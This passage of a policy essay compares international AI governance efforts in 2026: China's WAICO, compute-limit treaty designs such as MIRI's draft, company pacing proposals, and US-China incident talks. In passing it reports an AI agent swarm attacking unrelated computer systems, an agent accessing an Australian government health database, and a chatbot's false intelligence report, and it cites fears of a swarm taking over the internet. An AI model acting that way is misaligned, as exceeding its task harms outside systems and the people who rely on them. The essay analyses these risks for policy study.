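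At a closed discussion on 23 July that Tanner and colleagues summarise, speakers said that WAICO had no Western and few African participants. They were right about Western participants, but Stan's list shows that African countries made up ten of the 29 founders, or 34%, compared with 28% of the UN's membership. Sudan, Tanzania and Togo bring the African total to 13. About three quarters of African countries have stayed out, but the same is true of most regions.

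The speakers also noted that few of the signatories were high-level. The ministry's account names deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan and a coordinating minister from Indonesia, which is respectable for a founding ceremony. But a signatory's rank is weak evidence of a country's commitment, and whether the country ratifies the agreement will be a better test.

The absence of Western countries limits what WAICO can distribute. Most of the computing power in large AI supercomputers is in the United States, so WAICO has a small share of the scarcest resource. It is better placed to spread skills, software and openly released models, though Chinese companies have already done much of this. Participants in the July discussion suggested that China had built capacity abroad more through open-source model releases than through diplomatic commitments.

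Some WAICO members are clearly not choosing sides between the United States and China. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, at its summit in late June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Silva (2026), in *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out*, reads Brazil's membership as a hedge between the two powers. Several participants in the July discussion worried that WAICO and Pax Silica would deepen the division of AI governance into two camps. That risk is real, but overlapping membership reduces it, at least while neither group requires its members to leave the other.

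### Training places, regional centres and weather warnings

The day after the signing, Xi made three pledges for the next five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026):

- 5,000 training places in AI for developing countries;
- centres for cooperation on AI applications with six groupings: BRICS (a group of large emerging economies), the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, the African Union, the Arab League, and the regional blocs of Southeast Asia and of Latin America and the Caribbean;
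- use of Mazu, a Chinese weather-warning system that relies on AI, in 30 countries.

The training pledge amounts to 1,000 places a year. If China divided them equally among WAICO's other 37 members, each would get about 27. That many trained officials could transform Dominica's digital ministry but would make little difference in Indonesia. In practice each country would get fewer, because the pledge is also open to developing countries outside WAICO.

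Critics at the July discussion said WAICO was more about optics than clear commitments. Xi's pledges partly address this criticism because they include numbers and a five-year deadline. China has also begun to act on one of them. By 1 September Xi had announced the centre for the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members include China, Russia and several Central Asian states, together with 100 cooperation projects, according to Brasil de Fato's *China anuncia centro de IA e 100 projetos de cooperação* (2026).

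But these are China's promises, and none of them depends on WAICO. An African country can send officials on a course, or use a centre run with the African Union, without joining WAICO. So the pledges are good evidence that China will spend money on AI abroad but weak evidence that WAICO will. Membership would add something if it gave other governments a say in how course places and projects are shared out, but the official accounts don't indicate that it does.

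The Brazilian sociologist Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira told Xinhua in an interview, *Adhesión de Brasil a entidad sobre IA impulsada por China* (2026), that Brazil should have a closer alliance with China but needs its own strategy. He argues that Brazil will benefit fully only if it builds its own data centres and keeps control of data generated in the country. He says researchers and government bodies now pay large foreign technology companies because there is no domestic alternative. Replacing an American supplier with a Chinese one wouldn't solve that problem. His view is notable because he favours the alliance and Chinese state media published it.

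### The host's influence and the United Nations

China proposed WAICO, hosts it, and has by far the largest AI industry among the known members, so it would have influence even under equal voting. Other governments would probably look to Chinese engineers for draft standards, and standards based on Chinese products would suit Chinese exporters. The founders respond with the principle of "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", which the ministry cites from the agreement. The phrase is standard in Chinese diplomacy, and without published procedures nobody can check whether the principle constrains the host.

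Open-source AI is a better reply. A ministry that has downloaded a model can run it on its own computers and adapt it, and the developer can't switch it off. The ministry is therefore less dependent than if it used a closed model over the internet. But this protection lasts only as long as Chinese companies keep releasing strong models, and participants in the July discussion saw a shift towards staged releases under commercial pressure.

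China Economic Review, summarising the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system. Supporters can point to the reference to the UN Charter and to António Guterres's presence at the signing. According to Xinhua, the Secretary-General called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". He welcomed WAICO courteously, but the words Xinhua quotes only link it to earlier Chinese proposals and give it no role in the UN's work. WAICO is not a universal body, and his remark about seats is also an argument for having one.

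WAICO's independence need not make it a rival to the UN. The World Health Organization is legally separate from the UN and works with it under a formal agreement, which WAICO could also seek. Its effect on the UN's work will depend largely on what it does first. More training would add to UN programmes that are short of money. Harmonising technical standards would bring WAICO into a field where the UN's telecommunications agency and the International Organization for Standardization already work, and small countries would have to find staff for another set of meetings. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, sees a larger role for WAICO, saying that it could become a leading institution shaping the future of AI.

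### How much of this is about safety

Every official description of WAICO mentions safety, but only as a general aim. The Chinese ministry wants AI to develop in a safe direction, and the RCC lists promoting "safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI solutions". *Brasil adere iniciativa da China para regulação da Inteligência Artificial* (Farinelli, 2026) reports similar wording from Brazil's foreign ministry. None of these descriptions includes frontier model tests, incident reporting, red lines or inspections. In July, Xi promised to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, but through China's own laws, standards and ethical guidelines.

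China has supported more safety measures elsewhere than it has included in WAICO. Its 2025 Action Plan called for risk testing, managing AI by level of risk, and sharing information about threats between countries. Participants in the July discussion said that Chinese AI law also uses the same broad categories of risk as the international scientific reports (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk). They disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously before seeing evidence of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. WAICO therefore probably lacks safety provisions more because of the purpose China chose for it than because China lacked ideas.

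If WAICO takes up safety, it will most likely do so through technical standards. If members adopted a common method for testing models, a regulator in Tanzania could use results from Shanghai instead of building its own laboratory. WAICO's support for open-source AI works against safety, however, because nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them, even if someone later finds a dangerous capability. An organisation that promotes open release therefore has a particular reason to test models beforehand, but WAICO's founders have so far announced no such test.

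## A treaty with limits and inspections

Neither the Global Dialogue nor WAICO has inspectors or any power to limit what a developer builds. Supporters of a treaty on frontier AI want both, because they think the main danger comes from a race in which no developer can rely on its rivals' promises.

### Why a promise needs a check

Suppose two companies are close to building a dangerously capable model, and each would prefer that both spend an extra year on safety rather than both rush. If only one waits, it loses its customers and the dangerous model appears anyway, so each has a reason to rush. A joint promise doesn't remove that reason, since a company that keeps its word while the other cheats ends up worst off. A promise that outsiders can check at least weakens that reason, because each company can wait as long as inspectors report that the other is waiting too. Amodo's newsletter post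 *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* applies the same reasoning to the two leading states, which could use verification to slow down without naively trusting each other.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that a country would gain little by pausing alone. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce a pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

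Many people inside the companies describe themselves as caught in such a race. OpenAI's chief scientist hopes the industry slows down (Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026)). In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. In September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported a voluntary slowdown (The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026)).

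Such statements are weak evidence that a company is willing to slow down, since a slowdown that also binds its competitors does it little harm. Anthropic's conduct is better evidence. Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve the next one, but Anthropic has imposed a wait of only 14 days on itself, as Parekh (2026) writes in *AI*. Amodei calls these measures first steps, so the company may lengthen the wait. Still, the law would require a wait at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has accepted while its rivals are not bound.

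### Three designs that count computation

Most detailed proposals set their limits in compute, usually measured as the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Governments often learn what a model can do only after a company has trained it, but they can estimate the size of a training run in advance from the number of chips and how long they will run. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP.

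Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses this measure to answer critics who say that inspectors cannot control intangible software. He argues that training is a physical process, even if the finished model is intangible. By 2030 a single training run could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much power as a city of a million people uses. AI chip suppliers are also easier to monitor than nuclear suppliers because there are fewer of them. Many steps in AI chip production have one to three manufacturers, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59.

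Belfield's plan starts with national law. A company that intended to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, five times as many as GPT-4, would notify its government and submit a risk assessment, and might eventually need approval. An International AI Agency would then turn the national rules into common safeguards, monitor compliance and help other countries gain access to the technology. Unlike Trager's scheme, which would certify whole jurisdictions, the agency would monitor individual firms and data centres. Its staff would first compare what companies had published with what they had promised, then add remote monitoring and later perhaps on-site inspections. Regulators would halt a training run that broke the rules and might penalise the company and the data centre.

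Under a Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its rules, which would give states a reason to take part. Belfield's last institution is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models at a few secure sites, rather like a CERN for AI with restricted membership. Agreements with adversaries would come in its final phase. The project is hard to reconcile with the agency, which needs China to open its data centres to inspectors. Chinese leaders would have to agree to this while their rivals pooled resources to build the world's most capable model.

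Belfield expected all this to grow gradually out of existing arrangements, including an American executive order that required developers to report large training runs. A year later, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues already called it the "former" order in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). A plan that builds on national rules can lose those rules when a government changes.

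Al Ramiah and colleagues want a "Compute Pause Button", a system through which governments could stop all training above a limit. They compare it to taxation:

- Lawmakers set the rules, as a tax code does. The paper gives 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster of chips as examples from regulatory proposals, but wants an expert panel to revise any limit regularly.
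- Licences and customer checks prevent most violations in advance, much as an employer withholds tax from wages. Some chips would have built-in limits, and a global registry would follow chips from the factory to the buyer.
- Auditors look for cheating afterwards in supply chains and computing logs. Authorities could then seize illicit chips or fine a data centre.

Export controls and production quotas would pressure countries and companies that tried to stay outside the treaty. Limits built into chips would work even where no inspector is present, but chips already in use don't have them, and the paper concedes that some of the hardware is not ready.

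MIRI's design is the strictest. Scher and colleagues published the draft agreement in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) set out its fifteen articles again in May. The agreement would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations, which is a hundredth of Belfield's threshold and about a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4. Two widely used models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, were trained with four or five times as many operations as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues chose this limit because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

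### What the companies propose

The company proposals of 2026 are looser. In May, OpenAI supported a US-led body that would include China. In the Financial Times on 1 July, Altman described an international forum that would set safety standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and give the technology to countries and companies that follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He also wanted the forum to govern the AI laboratories and counter the commercial pressure to race.

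Countries would thus join to gain access and would presumably lose it after a breach. Access would matter a great deal to a country with no models of its own, but much less to China. On 21 September OpenAI asked Washington to lead work on technical standards for frontier AI, including for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems enhance their own capabilities (The News International's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026)). ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) asked whether Beijing would trust the United States to define those standards. In *AI policy window*, OpenAI also promises to advocate common approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. The trigger is a judgement about capability and risk rather than a number of operations.

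Two developments changed Amodei's mind about speed. One was that AI had begun to contribute substantially to building its successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with its task. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, fears that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

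1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, as banks sometimes do with supervisors. Anthropic has committed itself to this.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

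The evaluators would check commitments and report incidents, but only a law could attach a penalty to what they found. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) therefore outlines legislation with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and a general provision for pacing. Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He also wants the United States to negotiate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, which makes his third step harder. In Belfield's plan, access to chips persuades a state to accept inspection, but Amodei would ask China to accept limits without offering it the chips.

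### One training run under the MIRI draft

Imagine a company in Ohio that has 2,000 H100s, a common AI chip from the American company Nvidia, and wants to train a model with 5×10²³ operations. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips average half that speed in practice, the run will take about six days.

Under the proposed treaty, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which would cost around $500,000, must be in a monitored facility. A company that owns such a cluster must declare its chips and, if necessary, move them to a monitored facility. Governments search for undeclared chips with the help of sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. An international technical body tracks new chips from the factory and must approve each sale.

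A cluster of exactly 16 chips would escape these rules. At the same rate, it could reach 10²² operations, the level at which monitoring starts, in about two weeks. Reaching the prohibited level of 10²⁴ would take about four years, or perhaps half that with less precise arithmetic. So the exemption could let small runs go unmonitored, but it would not weaken the ban much unless somebody linked many small clusters together. That possibility helps explain why the draft also restricts research on distributed training.

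The planned run falls between the two thresholds, so the company declares it to the technical body, sending its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. The body's staff can read the data at the company's secure site to protect trade secrets. The agreement would forbid the company from later refining the finished model with more than 10²³ further operations.

**Inspection.** American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run. The technical body monitors the run, can ask for the model at set points, and can pause the run if it finds something alarming. Its staff also confirm that the chips are doing only what the company declared. Annual inspections would be of little use, because the company could pass the prohibited level in under two weeks. Any member can request a short-notice inspection of a facility it suspects, and the United States and China also use their own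 intelligence services.

If China suspects a hidden training run and sends an inquiry, the United States has five days to answer. The Executive Council, which at first includes only these two countries, can demand more monitoring, order a member to give up hardware or call for sanctions. Members may respond to a serious attempt to build superintelligence by restricting trade, freezing assets, refusing visas or appealing to the UN Security Council. As a last resort or in an emergency, they may also carry out a limited cyber or military attack. The attackers must explain themselves publicly and stop once the dangerous work stops. The council then reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

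The weak point of this procedure is the council, which decides by unanimity and has to approve short-notice inspections. A country under suspicion could therefore veto an inspection of its own data centre, and presumably also refuse to confirm its own violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled these inspections, avoids the problem because an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's council votes against it. Under MIRI's rules, the other side would have to rely on its own intelligence and interpret a veto as a sign of guilt. A mistake could be dangerous, because the permitted responses include force.

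A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice. During that year, the others may take steps to ensure that it does not keep the means to build superintelligence, and the departing member must cooperate. This is much stricter than an ordinary exit clause, but a government determined to leave is unlikely to hand over its chips.

Inspectors' ability to detect cheating depends partly on technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that, even under pessimistic assumptions, states could verify many agreements without speculative technology. Existing hardware would be enough for some, while others would need major investment first.

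The proposals compare as follows on four of the five questions:

| | Belfield | Al Ramiah and colleagues | MIRI | OpenAI | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins? | States that want advanced chips | In principle all states | The United States and China, then the rest through benefits or sanctions | Countries and companies that follow the rules | Companies, democracies and, if possible, other states |
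| What may it decide? | Safeguards for runs above 10²⁶ operations | Limits on training and chip production | A ban above 10²⁴ operations, and limits on research | Safety standards | Safety standards and limits on speed |
| Whom does it bind? | States, and developers through national law | Chip makers, data centres and developers | States, and developers through national law | Participating countries and companies | Developers, once there is a law |
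| How is compliance known? | Remote monitoring, later inspections | A chip registry and audits | Inspectors on site and national intelligence | Analysis by independent experts | Evaluators inside each company |

The Executive Council in MIRI's proposal would set the budget, so Washington and Beijing would have to agree on it. Governments and companies would both fund Belfield's allied project. Inspection is unlikely to be the largest expense in any strict design. Scher and colleagues accept that their design would impose costs on industry and financial markets, mostly because of the training that companies could no longer do.

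### Who would hold the power

Under the MIRI draft, two governments would control nearly all the world's advanced AI training, and the details of the technical body's model tests would normally stay secret. Scher and colleagues concede that this creates some opportunities for authoritarian rule, but they think the AI race creates more. They may be right about an uncontrolled race, though a country such as Brazil or India could reasonably object to both the race and the treaty. Other states may join the council later, but the draft favours a small council because a small group can change the rules quickly.

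The company proposals raise the opposite worry, that the companies would regulate themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's description of a race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic is winning it. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve the leader's position. Amodei himself says that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf wrote before the second essay, and his objection has less force against legislation with outside auditors than against a pact between companies. OpenAI also concedes, in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, that decisions about the pace of AI should be left to democratic processes rather than to any one laboratory.

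A democratic process in one country may still exclude everyone else. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a response to an earlier proposal by Amodei, argues that a coalition whose authority rests on democratic legitimacy weakens that legitimacy, and loses other states' cooperation, when it excludes them from writing the rules. Amodei's third step partly addresses this objection, since talks with authoritarian governments need not wait for the second step. But the common standards in the second step would still come from companies in democratic countries.

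### What the world would give up

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and any long halt would delay such benefits. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models, leave narrow applications such as medical diagnosis unrestricted, and allow the technical body to authorise some specialised training. Scher and colleagues still admit that the world would lose useful capabilities, possibly for decades. Less would be lost under Belfield's agency, because it would promote frontier development under supervision instead of stopping it.

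The two sides disagree more about whether developers can reduce the risk while they continue to build than about how large it is. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and they quote Amodei's own estimate of a 10 to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers, though only 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Amodei rejects the idea that the odds are fixed. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models, in his view, are capable enough for this, and an extra year or two of study could greatly lower the danger.

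MIRI's researchers answer that the hardest problems will appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If so, studying weaker models may create false confidence. Nobody can settle this in advance. That uncertainty supports limits that governments can tighten or loosen as evidence comes in, but it does not by itself support a threshold below the level of models already in use.

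### States outside and limits that age

A treaty among cautious states could move dangerous work to countries that haven't signed. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to attract nearly every other country with security guarantees and access to computing infrastructure, and to use sanctions on the rest. This is more plausible for AI than it would be for most technologies because the chip industry is concentrated, and a country that refuses to sign can't train a frontier model without advanced chips. Each new chip maker outside the agreement would weaken this argument.

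It also depends on whether the number of operations remains a fair guide to danger. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 8×10²⁴ today, more than either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B used. To keep the same models out of reach, governments would have to cut the limit to an eighth of its original level.

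Belfield, by contrast, would raise his threshold over time so that it continues to cover only the few largest models. This suits a regulator that wants to concentrate on the leading companies, but not one that wants to prevent a particular ability from being developed anywhere. Belfield acknowledges that his scenarios would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly. Amodei reports that AI itself has driven faster progress since the summer of 2026, which suggests that fixed limits now become outdated faster than they did when Belfield wrote.

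Each design has a way to update its thresholds. Al Ramiah and colleagues would test models on a broad set of tasks and lower the limit whenever a model reached a known level of performance with less compute. They note that the European Commission can already change the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without a full vote in parliament. MIRI's draft would let the head of the technical body change a key threshold in an emergency for up to 30 days before the council had to approve the change.

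MIRI would also restrict research that makes training much more efficient. This would address the reason limits become outdated, but it has serious drawbacks. Such research is harder to detect than a data centre, which inspectors can find by its electricity use, because a researcher may need only a notebook to work on a better algorithm. To enforce the restriction, governments would have to interview scientists, depend on whistleblowers and decide which ideas people may publish.

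### Does anyone in power want this?

Scher and colleagues say that the political will does not yet exist. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms the White House offered technology leaders at a September meeting as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." However, according to Amodei, a White House accord on superintelligence advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, which suggests some interest in outside checks but not in binding limits.

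MIRI replies that many policies look politically impossible until shortly before governments adopt them, and that a near miss or public pressure could change the situation quickly. That is true of the policies that were adopted, but many others never were, and those are easy to forget. Public opinion is slightly better evidence for MIRI's view. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. However, people want slower development for many reasons, including jobs and electricity use, and a voter who worries about a nearby data centre may not support letting Chinese inspectors into it.

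### Red lines first or an agency first

Supporters of binding limits also disagree about where to start. Some would begin with a few prohibitions that most governments could accept quickly, as the Global Call for AI Red Lines urges. MIRI's own path to adoption starts this way. The United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while each began to track chips at home. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits on training and test ways to verify them only after these steps. The incident channel that the two countries agreed to set up in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage.

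Belfield would build the organisation first and let its powers grow. He notes that the IAEA's earliest safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the agency gained powers to carry out more intrusive inspections later. His agency would start from the joint work of the AI safety institutes, whose tests would produce evidence about the risks. This answers the objection that governments don't yet agree on the danger, since the agency could help them assess it. But he expects the process to take years or even decades.

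Others doubt that there is so much time. The forum post *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* predicts that no technical agency will have spent years preparing when superintelligence becomes an emergency. The American president would have to make critical decisions quickly with whatever tools existed, and a deal with China would follow in phases. The forecasting group AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, has changed its plan for a different reason. It used to put an international agreement before serious domestic rules, but now thinks that starting at home may be better. American limits would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on.

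A red line would not slow the race without inspectors, since neither side could tell whether the other had crossed it. The inspection agency would also need a clear rule, or it would have little to inspect. Governments can register large clusters and test inspection methods without a treaty, and this work would be useful whether the rule or the agency comes first. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes build the technical skills together. Training an inspector takes longer than producing a joint declaration, and if the forecast of a scramble is correct, governments will have to choose among the tools that already work when the emergency begins.

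## National control and direct talks between the United States and China

The proposed treaties depend on American consent, but the American government rejects them. It wants each country to regulate AI at home and choose its own partners for cooperation. Since September 2026, the United States has cooperated with China on a narrow set of risks.

### The case against global control

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has made this case to the UN Security Council twice. On 24 September 2025, a day before the launch of the Global Dialogue, he told the Council that the United States "totally rejects" international bodies' attempts to impose global governance on AI. It would rather work with like-minded nations, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic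 account, adds that he expected the United States to lead in AI permanently.

Part of the argument for national control concerns innovation. In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios said that AI could not bring a brighter future if it was "subject to bureaucracies and centralised control", as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports. A global regulator would need many governments to agree before it could correct a bad rule, and until then the rule would apply everywhere. When countries regulate separately, one country's mistake does less damage and the others can learn from it.

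The government also worries about helping its rivals. President Trump has dismissed fears of existential danger as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Media backed by the Chinese state made the opposite accusation, that Amodei was spreading fear to keep the United States ahead. The two accusations can't both be right about the same slowdown. Trump's accusation is strongest against promises that nobody can check, because American companies might be the only ones to keep them.

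Another objection concerns liberty. Kratsios says the United States rejects any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The underlying concern is presumably accountability. American voters can remove politicians who regulate AI badly, but they could not remove the leaders of a UN agency, and authoritarian governments would have a say in choosing those leaders.

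When Kratsios returned to the Council on 23 September 2026, he said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He repeated the warning on X after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping later that week, but this time he began with a commitment to "diplomacy and dialogue on super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. The administration still rejects global rules for AI, but it has become more willing to hold talks.

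The UN does not yet have anything resembling a scheme of control, and its Global Dialogue cannot bind anyone. But the worry that it will drift towards one has some basis, because Guterres wants a shared framework within a year, and Zeng and colleagues would eventually make a UN platform's rules binding on states. A government that opposes that outcome has good reason to object early.

The case for national control is weaker when an incident crosses a border. On the day Kratsios spoke in 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Australia is an American ally with capable regulators, but its own regulation protects Australians from such an agent only if the United States also regulates well.

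### Pax Silica

The main American offer to other countries is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths, a group of metals that electronics makers need. Its founding declaration is non-binding. Ten partners joined at its second summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories, according to Tanner and colleagues. The new partners were Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

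A larger group of 35 countries, including the United States, signed a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership", which favours a pro-growth approach to AI. At least 11 of them had not joined Pax Silica. The statement shows that many governments are comfortable with the American emphasis on growth, but not that they share Kratsios's objection to the UN. El Salvador, for example, joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the Global Dialogue in Geneva.

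On 1 July the State Department invited applications to the Pax Fund, a modest fund that uses money originally set aside under the CHIPS Act, an American law that subsidises chip production. The department expects to make three awards of between $1 million and $50 million each, or $150 million at most. They would pay for a digital platform that certifies the origin of chips, AI equipment and minerals so that shipments clear customs faster, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. The platform could make trade more reliable, but it would not provide data centres to countries that lack computing power.

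The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents the American approach as a better offer than WAICO. Its main evidence is a 2 September statement in which G20 innovation ministers agreed on pro-innovation policy and workforce development. But China's representatives joined that consensus, so the statement is weak evidence of which side other countries prefer.

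Pax Silica's aims, as Tanner and colleagues describe them, also leave out most of what the treaty's supporters want, including testing frontier models and responding to accidents. Beijing objects to the selective membership of such groups. When a journalist asked on 16 November about an AI supply-chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine countries, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive "small circles", according to China News Service. WAICO has no Western members, but it has invited other states to join.

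### Thirty days before release

At home, the administration relies on voluntary cooperation. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, creates a classified process for deciding which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or approval. It also requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to help companies and critical infrastructure operators coordinate finding and fixing software vulnerabilities.

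The order does not specify what officials should do in the 30 days beyond deciding whether a model is covered. Tanner and colleagues point out that it never directly mentions testing. A developer could comply fully with the order without anyone testing its model for dangerous abilities. The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology only advises. Yet that institute houses the American AI safety institute, which has its own testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. It is unclear whether those agreements will be linked to the order's process.

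If the designation process is classified, an allied government may not know whether American officials have examined a model that its hospitals or banks are about to use. It would then have to trust the US government's judgement or test the model itself.

In practice, the administration combines voluntary rules with considerable pressure on companies, which makes the appeal to liberty less persuasive. It held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

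### Why begin with two powers

Some supporters of stronger cooperation also think it has to begin with the United States and China, because a deal between the two would cover most frontier development. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials argue that talks could also serve the United States' own interests by giving it valuable insight into China's progress, risks and vulnerabilities.

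Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to talk regularly before a crisis arrives. Such a crisis may already have come close. Wang Zhiyuan (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, summarises a CNN story about an American intelligence analyst who used an AI chatbot in the spring of 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN had four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

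Wang suggests that the near miss led to the US-China incident channel, because the two sides met two days after CNN published the story on 18 September. The timing is weak evidence, since the two governments had agreed on new AI talks in May and were planning them by July, as Asia Times (2026) reported.

Also, a hotline would probably not have stopped the operation. The American officers believed the report, so they had no reason to call Beijing about an AI error, and they would probably not have believed a Chinese denial. A channel would have been more useful after a boarding, when Washington needed to explain its mistake quickly. Better checks on AI-generated intelligence would have helped earlier, and each country can introduce them on its own.

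### One agreement in two versions

The two sides held their first AI talks under Trump on 20 September, during trade consultations in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Chip export controls were not on the agenda, and the talks went ahead less than two weeks after American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of someone else's. Both governments were evidently willing to discuss accidents without first settling their disputes over competition.

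Xi then paid a state visit to Washington. He urged Trump to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). At the end of the visit each government published its own list of results: The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and a Chinese text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their passages on AI are nearly identical, with a few differences:

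| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House says both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text doesn't use it. For now the difference is mostly one of vocabulary, since Trump means the same technology. It could matter later if somebody reads the American text literally and excludes incidents involving less capable systems. For example, a chatbot's false report about a cargo ship is clearly an AI incident, but few people would call that chatbot superintelligent.

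Neither passage defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. The American side had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Wang reports that the two sides still disagree about who decides whether a threat is serious enough, since China does not want the United States to set the threshold alone.

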